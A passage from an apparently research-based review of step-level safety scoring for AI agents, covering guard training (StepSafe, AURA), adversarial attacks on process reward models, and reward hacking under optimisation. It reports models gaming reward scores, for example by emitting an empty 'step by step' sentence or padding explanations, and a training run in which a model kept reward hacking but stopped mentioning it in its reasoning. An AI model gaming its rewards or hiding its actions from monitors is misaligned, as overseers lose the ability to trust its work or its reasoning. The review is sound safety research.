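| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe trajectory | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if the harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Gu and colleagues illustrate the first row with an agent that handles personal data while preparing a report it has permission to produce. A guard that reacted to the data in the first two steps would block the authorised report. Suppose the third step sends the report, and the policy allows only recipients inside the company. If an outside address first appears at step 3, the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step are all at step 3. The guard's reward is then highest if it allows the first two steps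 and stops the third. If the agent looks up the outside address at step 2, the signal moves to step 2, where the best decision is to ask who should receive the report.

The rewards in the table also determine how sure a guard should be before it interrupts. Let $p$ be the probability that a step lies between the signal and the boundary, and assume that otherwise nothing is wrong. Continuing has an expected reward of $1 - 2p$ and asking has $2p - 1$, so asking is better only when $p$ is above 50%. Training lowers this threshold because about 85% of the annotated steps need no intervention, but they get only half of the total weight. If all steps of one kind counted equally, the threshold would fall to about 15%, which is still far above the risk from a step that leads to harm 2% of the time.

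StepSafe's training also keeps later mistakes from lowering the reward for earlier decisions. If a guard rightly continues at step 1 but misses the violation at step 3, a single reward for the whole run penalises both decisions, so StepSafe compares each decision only with others sampled at the same prefix. When both methods were tested from the same untrained model, StepSafe's let through 26.4% of violations, compared with 31.5% for whole-run rewards, but left fewer safe trajectories alone (70.1% instead of 73.4%).

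The graded reward table mainly affected when the guard intervened. The guard detected violations about equally well with a simple reward for intervening or not intervening, but the graded table increased the share of unsafe trajectories in which its first stop fell exactly on the boundary from 26.5% to 30.7%.

The training data also contain 512 pairs of trajectories, one unsafe and one harmless, that share every record before the boundary and differ at the boundary in one element, such as the recipient or a permission. If steps were labelled by how their trajectory ends, the shared steps would be labelled both safe and unsafe, which would pull their scores towards 0.5. Gu and colleagues therefore label all the shared steps "continue". *StepGuard* (2026), an earlier guard, also uses safe and unsafe continuations of a shared prefix.

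### What the results show

Gu and colleagues summarise accuracy with *Youden's J*, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, the share of safe trajectories that the guard flags at least once. A guard that flags everything, nothing, or at random has a J of 0, and a perfect guard has a J of 1, or 100 on the scale used here. Unlike precision, J does not depend on the share of trajectories that are unsafe.

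The table gives results over five benchmarks with 4,033 trajectories in total. All figures are multiplied by 100.

| Guard | Unsafe, not stopped in time | Safe, never flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| StepGuard | 32.7 | 78.5 | 46.2 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7 | 74.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 18.0 | 82.5 | 66.6 |

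ShieldAgent shows why J is useful. It stops nearly every violation, but only by flagging about two thirds of safe trajectories. The smaller StepSafe model stops more violations than StepGuard and flags fewer safe trajectories, and its lead is large compared with the variation between three training runs (a standard deviation of 0.8). General models with a suitable prompt still do better than StepSafe. The four that Gu and colleagues tested had a J between 55.7 and 66.6.

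A J of 53.0 would still be too low for a guard that blocks actions without review. It corresponds to catching 73% of unsafe trajectories and flagging 20% of safe ones. If 1% of trajectories were unsafe, about 96 of every 100 flags would be false alarms.

The paired test is more encouraging. Gu and colleagues matched safe and unsafe trajectories for the same task, producing 327 pairs from 36 tasks. The smaller StepSafe model classified both trajectories correctly in 75.5% of pairs, up from 36.4% before training. A guard that judged only the task could not do this, because it would give both trajectories the same label.

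### Who decided when the evidence was sufficient

Models placed all the landmarks without human annotators. GPT-5.6 proposed them, and a separate model checked each proposed label and could revise or reject it. The checking model saw only the prefix and the proposed label. It looked for typical errors, such as inferring permission from a tool's availability. Automatic checks then confirmed that every quotation matched the prefix and that no label referred to future events.

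The labelling model, however, read the whole trajectory before placing the landmarks. Its instructions define the signal as the earliest action that reveals intent or preparation for the later violation, and an action is easier to recognise as preparation once the violation is known. The signal may therefore partly reflect hindsight, although the check from the prefix should remove the worst cases. Gu and colleagues call the opening of the window subjective, so they measure timing from the last preventable step, which depends on an irreversible action.

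To test the labels for the last preventable step, they compared the share of unsafe trajectories that each of 14 guards flagged at any point with the share it flagged by that step. The two shares ranked the guards in almost the same order and differed by at most 2.3 points for 12 of them. If the labelled step were often too early, many correct interventions would count as late, and the shares would diverge. The comparison can't detect labels that are too late, because the shares would match perfectly if the labelling model had always chosen the final action. It also doesn't test the signal or the boundary.

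These doubts affect the claims about timing more than the J scores, which use the benchmarks' own labels for whole trajectories. The trajectories are also short, with few actions before the harm, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about harmful combinations of steps that are far apart. Because StepSafe judged recordings, the lack of a flag on a safe trajectory doesn't show that an agent would have finished its task.

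### AURA and everyday actions that conflict

Driving and answering a message are each fairly safe, but doing both at once is dangerous. Adak and colleagues built AURA to address risks of this kind, where a model's advice unintentionally enables harm because it doesn't account for how actions interact. AURA scores each step for coherence and safety.

The training data consist of 2,550 described situations, most involving two human activities, and 7,506 questions about them. Language models wrote 15,011 reasoning trajectories of about seven steps each. GPT-4o labelled each step using the situation, the question and the earlier steps as context, and a second model reviewed the labels.

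On held-out steps, AURA's scorer reached an F1 of 0.81 to 0.82 for safety. The best existing safety model reached 0.65, and reward models trained for reasoning stayed below 0.4. Only AURA's scorer had trained on this dataset's GPT-4o labels, so part of its lead may come from having learned how GPT-4o labels steps.

The scorer did worst where combinations of steps matter most. Its F1 was 0.73 to 0.76 at steps two to four, compared with 0.94 at the first step and 0.93 at the last. Adak and colleagues report that it misjudged over 28% of cases about physical harm and fewer than 12% of cases about ordinary goals. It missed the danger of hiking on exposed ridges during a thunderstorm, and it struggled with cases in which a driver discusses a film or glances at a phone.

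The labels also probably don't measure whether a step enables harm. GPT-4o was instructed to mark a step as unsafe if it "introduces or implies a risk or harmful situation". In a published example, someone asks what happens if a person trips on an extension cord while carrying a heavy load. The step explaining that a cord can be a tripping hazard is labeled unsafe, even though it is a warning. A scorer trained on such labels learns partly to detect mentions of danger.

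AURA uses the scores to choose among whole responses. A judge model compared the chosen responses from five language models with reference trajectories from the dataset, and a response succeeded if it was rated at least as safe and logical as its reference. The average success rate rose from 22% to 65% when AURA chose the best of eight responses. The step scorer without AURA's self-critique stage reached 26%, and self-critique without the scorer reached 38%, so most of the gain came from using both. The judge's instructions described the references as annotated by humans, although GPT-4o had supplied the labels, which may have led the judge to give the references too much weight.

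Five human annotators compared 100 pairs of responses and preferred AURA's in 81% of them, which supports the claim that AURA selects safer responses. But the human checks covered only questions and whole responses, so they don't show that the individual step scores are right.

### Evidence outside the prefix

StepSafe and AURA can detect a harmful combination only if both parts are in their input. People can spread related requests over separate conversations, so any one conversation may lack the evidence. A better reward model cannot fix this, because if the input contains only one of the two harmless parts, the correct score for harm already present is zero and the correct forecast of later harm is only a base rate.

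Providers could respond by scoring an account's whole history instead of a single conversation. If both parts come from the same account, the scorer's input then includes A, and the combination is as visible as it would be in one trace. Franco and Gershenson consider the same remedy for groups of agents. A monitor that read every agent's context would help, but the agents may belong to different parties, and there may be no single monitor with access to all of them.

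The loss of privacy is hard to reduce, because the system has to store steps that look harmless. If a provider kept only suspicious steps, it would delete A, which scores 0.02 when it appears but is needed to interpret B. To catch combinations that nobody has listed in advance, the provider has to keep and link a large share of ordinary conversations, including those about health, money and relationships.

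Longer histories also produce more false alarms, because errors accumulate with every check and unrelated conversations can look dangerous together by coincidence. An account with 500 conversations contains 124,750 pairs. If one harmless pair in a million looked like a dangerous combination, and these coincidences were independent, about 12% of such accounts would trigger a false alarm. Shared accounts make this worse, since the two conversations in a pair may come from different people in the same family or company who know nothing of each other's requests.

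A provider could limit this kind of scoring to a few very severe harms and have a person review each alarm before restricting an account. That would prevent many wrongful restrictions, but the reviewers would have to read private conversations, most of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

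## How step scores hold up under attack and optimisation

A scorer that is accurate on ordinary text can fail on text chosen for its high score. Suppose a scorer gives safer responses higher scores and rates 999 of every 1,000 correctly. The remaining one is harmful, but the scorer gives it the highest score of all. If a system shows one response at random, the user gets the harmful one 0.1% of the time. If it writes 1,000 responses and shows the one with the highest score, the user gets a harmful one 63% of the time. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of responses are harmful and outscore every harmless one, the chance of picking one of them from $N$ responses is

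$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

A test on ordinary text measures $\varepsilon$ but says nothing about $N$.

Selection by score can happen when an attacker rewrites a request until the guard lets an answer through, when a ranking system keeps the best-scoring response, or when training makes a model write more of whatever scored well. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check whether high-scoring answers are correct.

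### Changes of style and changes of logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of PRMs for mathematics. The Skywork models forecast how likely a solution is to succeed, so the researchers used the score at the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest score of any step, which is closer to a measure of error already present.

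GPT-4o changed solutions from *ProcessBench* in eight ways. Four changes left the mathematics intact, so the score should have stayed the same. The other four removed or altered the question, or added an unfounded assumption to the solution. The table gives the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
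| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution to a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style hardly affected either model's scores, but both models reacted unevenly to broken logic. Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 on average when a solution contained an unfounded assumption. According to the paper's main text, Skywork reliably penalised solutions that answered a different question, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, while Qwen barely reacted. But the paper's averages show a larger fall for Qwen, so it is unclear which model handles this case better.

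A harm scorer with the same weakness would give a chemistry step the same score in a school lesson as in a reply to someone planning a poisoning.

### Additions that raise the score

Tiwari and colleagues then searched for short additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, using access to the PRMs' internals. They optimised the additions on eight solutions and tested them on eight others. These are the average scores without and with the longest additions:

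| PRM | Solutions used in the search | New solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

The smallest model was easy to fool, and the additions worked almost as well on solutions not used in the search. The researchers suggest that the larger Skywork model's size protected it, and that using the minimum step score protected Qwen because raising one step's score lowered others.

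The Qwen result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The search was meant to raise the score but ended below the starting point, so adding nothing would have worked better. This shows that one search method failed, but the model may still give high scores to some bad text.

### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, using only the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The language model had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only a sentence stating that it would solve them step by step.

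That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a PRM that looks for wrong steps can correctly give it a full score. The mistake was treating the absence of errors as progress towards a solution.

The low accuracy is less informative than the rise in reward, because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems anyway. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same model in eight ways, and it never solved more than about 3% of the AIME problems. The AIME experiment therefore shows that the reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but not how much ability such training destroys.

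To find out where the reward came from, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions that the Skywork-trained model wrote for new problems, keeping the mathematical content the same:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The researchers attribute the removed part to style and the rest to content. However, an elaborate but wrong solution can stay elaborate and wrong after rephrasing, so more than 43% of the gain may be unrelated to better mathematics.

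Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average. The training experiment used the smaller PRM, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a test on ordinary solutions can easily miss that a PRM gives higher scores to steps containing certain phrases if those phrases are rare until training makes them common.

This also limits the paraphrase check in *SFCoT*, which could catch text that scores well only because of its exact wording but would miss text that keeps its undeserved score in every paraphrase. More than half of the gain here remained after paraphrasing.

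### Which errors training exploits

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. If $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects, random errors scale the learning signal by

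$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Gu and colleagues used Youden's J for StepSafe. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% reached with correct rewards.

A systematic error can do much more damage if the model can learn to trigger it. In another study, on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing one particular word. The model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A reward model's accuracy or J on a fixed test set therefore can't show whether it is safe to train on, because neither measure distinguishes random errors from ones a model can learn to trigger.

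*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this more precisely with a task where a computer can score the reasoning exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's level of authorisation. A language model has to explain which features settled the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the researchers could compute every minimal set of features that determines each decision.

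The true reward is the F1 score of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of features that the model cites), with penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. It applies to the whole explanation rather than to each step, but it assesses the reasons given as well as the answer.

The researchers then trained models on deliberately flawed versions of this reward. One version checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, this version gives full marks. The true reward is about 0.55, because precision is 3/8 and recall is 1.

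Models learned to pad their explanations in this way. Before this training, the true reward was 0.731 on programs the model had not seen.

| Reward used in training | Score under that reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The failure in the last row has a different cause. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got the same reward, so in 137 of 150 updates the model had no differences in reward to learn from. A harm score could cause the same problem if it gave zero to almost every step.

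Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues calculated how often each flawed reward ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The sufficiency check did so in about 21% of pairs. Random errors in reading 30% of the features raised this to about 31%. For the same share of wrong rankings, however, rewards that were too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that were too strict. Compared with training on the exact reward, training on the sufficiency check lowered the true reward in all ten repeat runs. The loss was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied too much to predict. These results come from small models on one kind of task.

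The *SAVeR²* reward for naming every key risk doesn't fall if the model also names irrelevant ones. A model trained on it might therefore learn to list remote dangers in every trace, just as the models in the recall experiment learned to cite features that didn't matter.

### Judges that respond to irrelevant wording

Harm scores often rely on a language model as a judge, and some judges are easily swayed by text with no relevant content. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which responses consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase led judges to accept wrong answers. The average false acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. These are older models, but larger judges were not consistently less prone to this error.

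In another reviewed study, judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while classifiers that directly output a score resisted them. Further training on known weaknesses helped one judge considerably, but a new search still found text that it wrongly accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

Using several judges offers less protection than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Several datasets of harmful reasoning use the majority label from three models, so a mistake that all three share could remain in the data.

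These experiments tested judges of correctness, so the percentages do not apply to safety judges. In the closest comparison for harm, Li and colleagues (2025) found that guard models overlook risky steps in a trace with a safe conclusion. That conclusion is irrelevant to a score for harm already present, because the dangerous step remains in the trace, but it is legitimate evidence for a score that predicts whether the answer will be harmful. A robustness test for a safety judge therefore has to specify which score the judge is meant to give before treating a change of wording as irrelevant.

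### Using step scores only as a fallback

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, reduces the pressure on step scores by using them only when a more reliable check gives no guidance. During training, a language model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks whether they are right. If some are right and some wrong, VeriGate uses only the program's results. If all are wrong, the results are identical and the model can't learn from them, so VeriGate uses a process reward model's step scores to distinguish between the answers. For the smaller model they trained, every answer was wrong on about 46% of problems in a standard training set before training and on 40% after one pass through the data.

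The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The PRM is the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Tiwari and colleagues tested.

| Reward | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 71.0% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate without the restriction | 67.7% | 7.2% |
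| VeriGate | 72.1% | 27.7% |

Using step scores as the whole reward cut accuracy on GSM8K by more than half. This is clearer evidence of damage than the AIME result, because the model could solve most GSM8K problems with ordinary training. Restricting when the scores count removed nearly all of the loss. VeriGate also combines the scores differently, but this gained only 2.4 percentage points on AMC over the restricted product. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 83 problems, so the gain would be two problems.

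Training on step scores sometimes works. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 92.0% on GSM8K with the product of step scores as its reward, compared with 92.3% with the answer checker.

VeriGate also compares each step with the average for the same problem, so the model gains nothing from a habit that raises all the scores for a problem by the same amount. Padding an attempt with extra steps can still increase the reward, because each step's reward is the sum of its own score and those of all later steps. If every step scores 0.5, the opening step gets 2 in a four-step attempt and 4 in an eight-step one, so training favours the opening of the longer attempt.

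To check whether the models had exploited the training PRM, Agrawal and colleagues scored their responses with a second PRM not used in training. On hard problems, the model trained only on step scores averaged 0.51 under the training PRM but 0.03 under the second. VeriGate averaged 0.20 under the training PRM and 0.14 under the second. Both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference between them.

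A developer could try the same arrangement for harm, with a careful judge of finished responses in place of the answer checker. Step scores would then matter only when every sampled response to a prompt was harmful, and they might show which response came closest to being harmless. Training could still exploit the judge's errors.

### Choosing among responses that pass a safety filter

The evidence most closely related to harmfulness concerns finished responses. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a common system in which a language model writes $N$ responses, a guard model removes those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest from the rest. They call it *safety hacking* when the chosen response passes the guard but is unsafe. For this to happen, the guard must wrongly pass an unsafe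 response and the reward model must wrongly rank it above every safe one.

The paper proves that generating more responses can make safety hacking almost certain, even with a guard that rarely errs. The outcome depends on which responses get the highest rewards. Suppose 0.1% of responses are unsafe, pass the guard and outscore every safe response. In the paper's example of this kind, the guard's typical error (root mean square) can be about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet with 3,000 responses, the system picks an unsafe one 95% of the time.

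The measured effect was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from three sets of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the responses, and a separate classifier identified which were actually unsafe. The table gives the share of chosen responses that passed the guard but were unsafe.

| Reward model | One response | Best of 256 |
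|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-Reward | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Both reward models ranked the same responses after the same filter, so the difference comes from how they score them. With 256 responses, only unsafe ones remained after filtering in 1.6% of cases. Beaver ranked an unsafe response above the available safe ones in a further 11.7% of cases, and Skywork-Reward did so in 5.3%. Choosing from more responses made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork-Reward. The separate classifier makes mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain.

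Wachi and colleagues also tested a rule that limits how far the choice can depart from a random pick among the responses that passed. With Beaver, the rule kept the rate close to that of a random pick. With Skywork-Reward, the rate was 8.7%, worse than taking the top response. Such a limit prevents the worst outcomes but loses some of the benefit of a good ranking.

This system does not select for high safety scores among responses that have passed the guard. Selecting by the guard's own score would also favour responses that the guard wrongly scores as safe. This need not be harmful at a modest scale, since the search in *SAFFRON-1* used similar scores and made jailbreaks less successful. Wachi and colleagues do not cover searches that score unfinished responses in their proofs. They suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they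 did not test this.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks harmless

A model can improve the harm score of its reasoning either by abandoning a harmful plan or by no longer writing the plan down, and it gets the same reward in both cases.

Google observed something similar with *reward hacking*, here meaning shortcuts that pass a task's automatic check without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. They use it to illustrate why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of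 hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacks the model did not mention quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that counted hacking terms would have shown a large apparent improvement. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the hacks were shortcuts on tasks rather than help with harmful requests.

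Reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty targets it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to hack their tasks. When training penalised them for departing from the original model's behaviour, they still hacked, but their written reasoning was about solving the problem properly. This is possibly because the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such sentences. Rewarding harmless answers might affect the reasoning in a similar way, because the same network produces both.

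Rewarding harmless reasoning has worked well in some safety training. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the safety of the whole trace, nearly all of the model's answers to harmful requests were safe. Google's run may have gone differently because of what else it rewarded. A successful shortcut presumably still earned the reward for completing the task, so the model gained most by taking it silently. Nothing in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues rewarded harmful answers. The danger should therefore be greatest for agents that get a reward for finishing a task, when the easiest way to finish breaks a rule.

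The effect on a harm score depends on what the score measures. If a model stops writing out its harmful plans, a score for harm already present in the trace can stay accurate, because the trace contains no harm. A score that forecasts harm from the text loses its evidence, and may stay low until the model produces a harmful answer or action. A probe might still find that evidence in the model's activations, as Chan and colleagues found for traces that did not match their answers. But if developers also trained the model against the probe, they would be optimising another imperfect score.

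### From mathematics to harm

The statistical argument applies equally to harm, since it requires only that some bad text scores better than all good text. The finding that models exploit errors they can trigger should also apply, because training responds to the reward whatever its subject. However, neither point establishes how easily harm scorers can be fooled. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The 43% attributed to style and the fall in accuracy on GSM8K therefore do not predict the size of these effects for harm.

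The collapse under the Qwen PRM would also look different with a harm score, because an empty response to a harmful request is harmless and correctly scores low, whereas an empty solution to a mathematics problem is a failure. Training on a harm score alone could therefore produce a model that avoids harm by saying nothing useful. Developers would have to add a reward for helpfulness, and the two rewards would conflict on prompts where the most helpful-looking answer is dangerous. The Beaver results suggest how training on both can go wrong.

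Some harm may be harder to disguise than a mathematical error. Instructions for making a weapon have to be understandable to the person who receives them, which limits how innocent a useful answer can look. A reasoning trace only has to help the model reach its answer, and the model may not need to write down the harmful part at all. Optimisation should therefore make scores for hidden reasoning less reliable than scores for harm already present in visible text.

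The pressure on a step score depends on how developers use it. A filter on ordinary traffic faces little, because most users are not trying to get past it, but a persistent attacker creates more. If a guard misses 5% of harmful responses and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Ranking only selects from the model's ordinary responses, so a fault that occurs once in a million responses rarely matters when choosing the best of 16. Guided search can reach rarer text with the same model, because keeping the best of four options at each of ten steps can lead to a response that ordinary sampling would produce about once in a million attempts.

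Training puts the most pressure on a score because each update makes the exploited text more common, so the next update rewards it more often. A fault too rare to appear in any test can become the model's usual behaviour, as the empty sentence did within 100 updates.

The experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues still needs to be repeated with a step-level harm score as the reward. Harmfulness has no exact measure, so people who did not label the training data would have to judge samples of the model's reasoning and answers throughout training. If the harm score kept falling while their judgements stayed the same, the model would be exploiting the score. For agents, they would also need to check the actions, since the written reasoning might no longer mention them.
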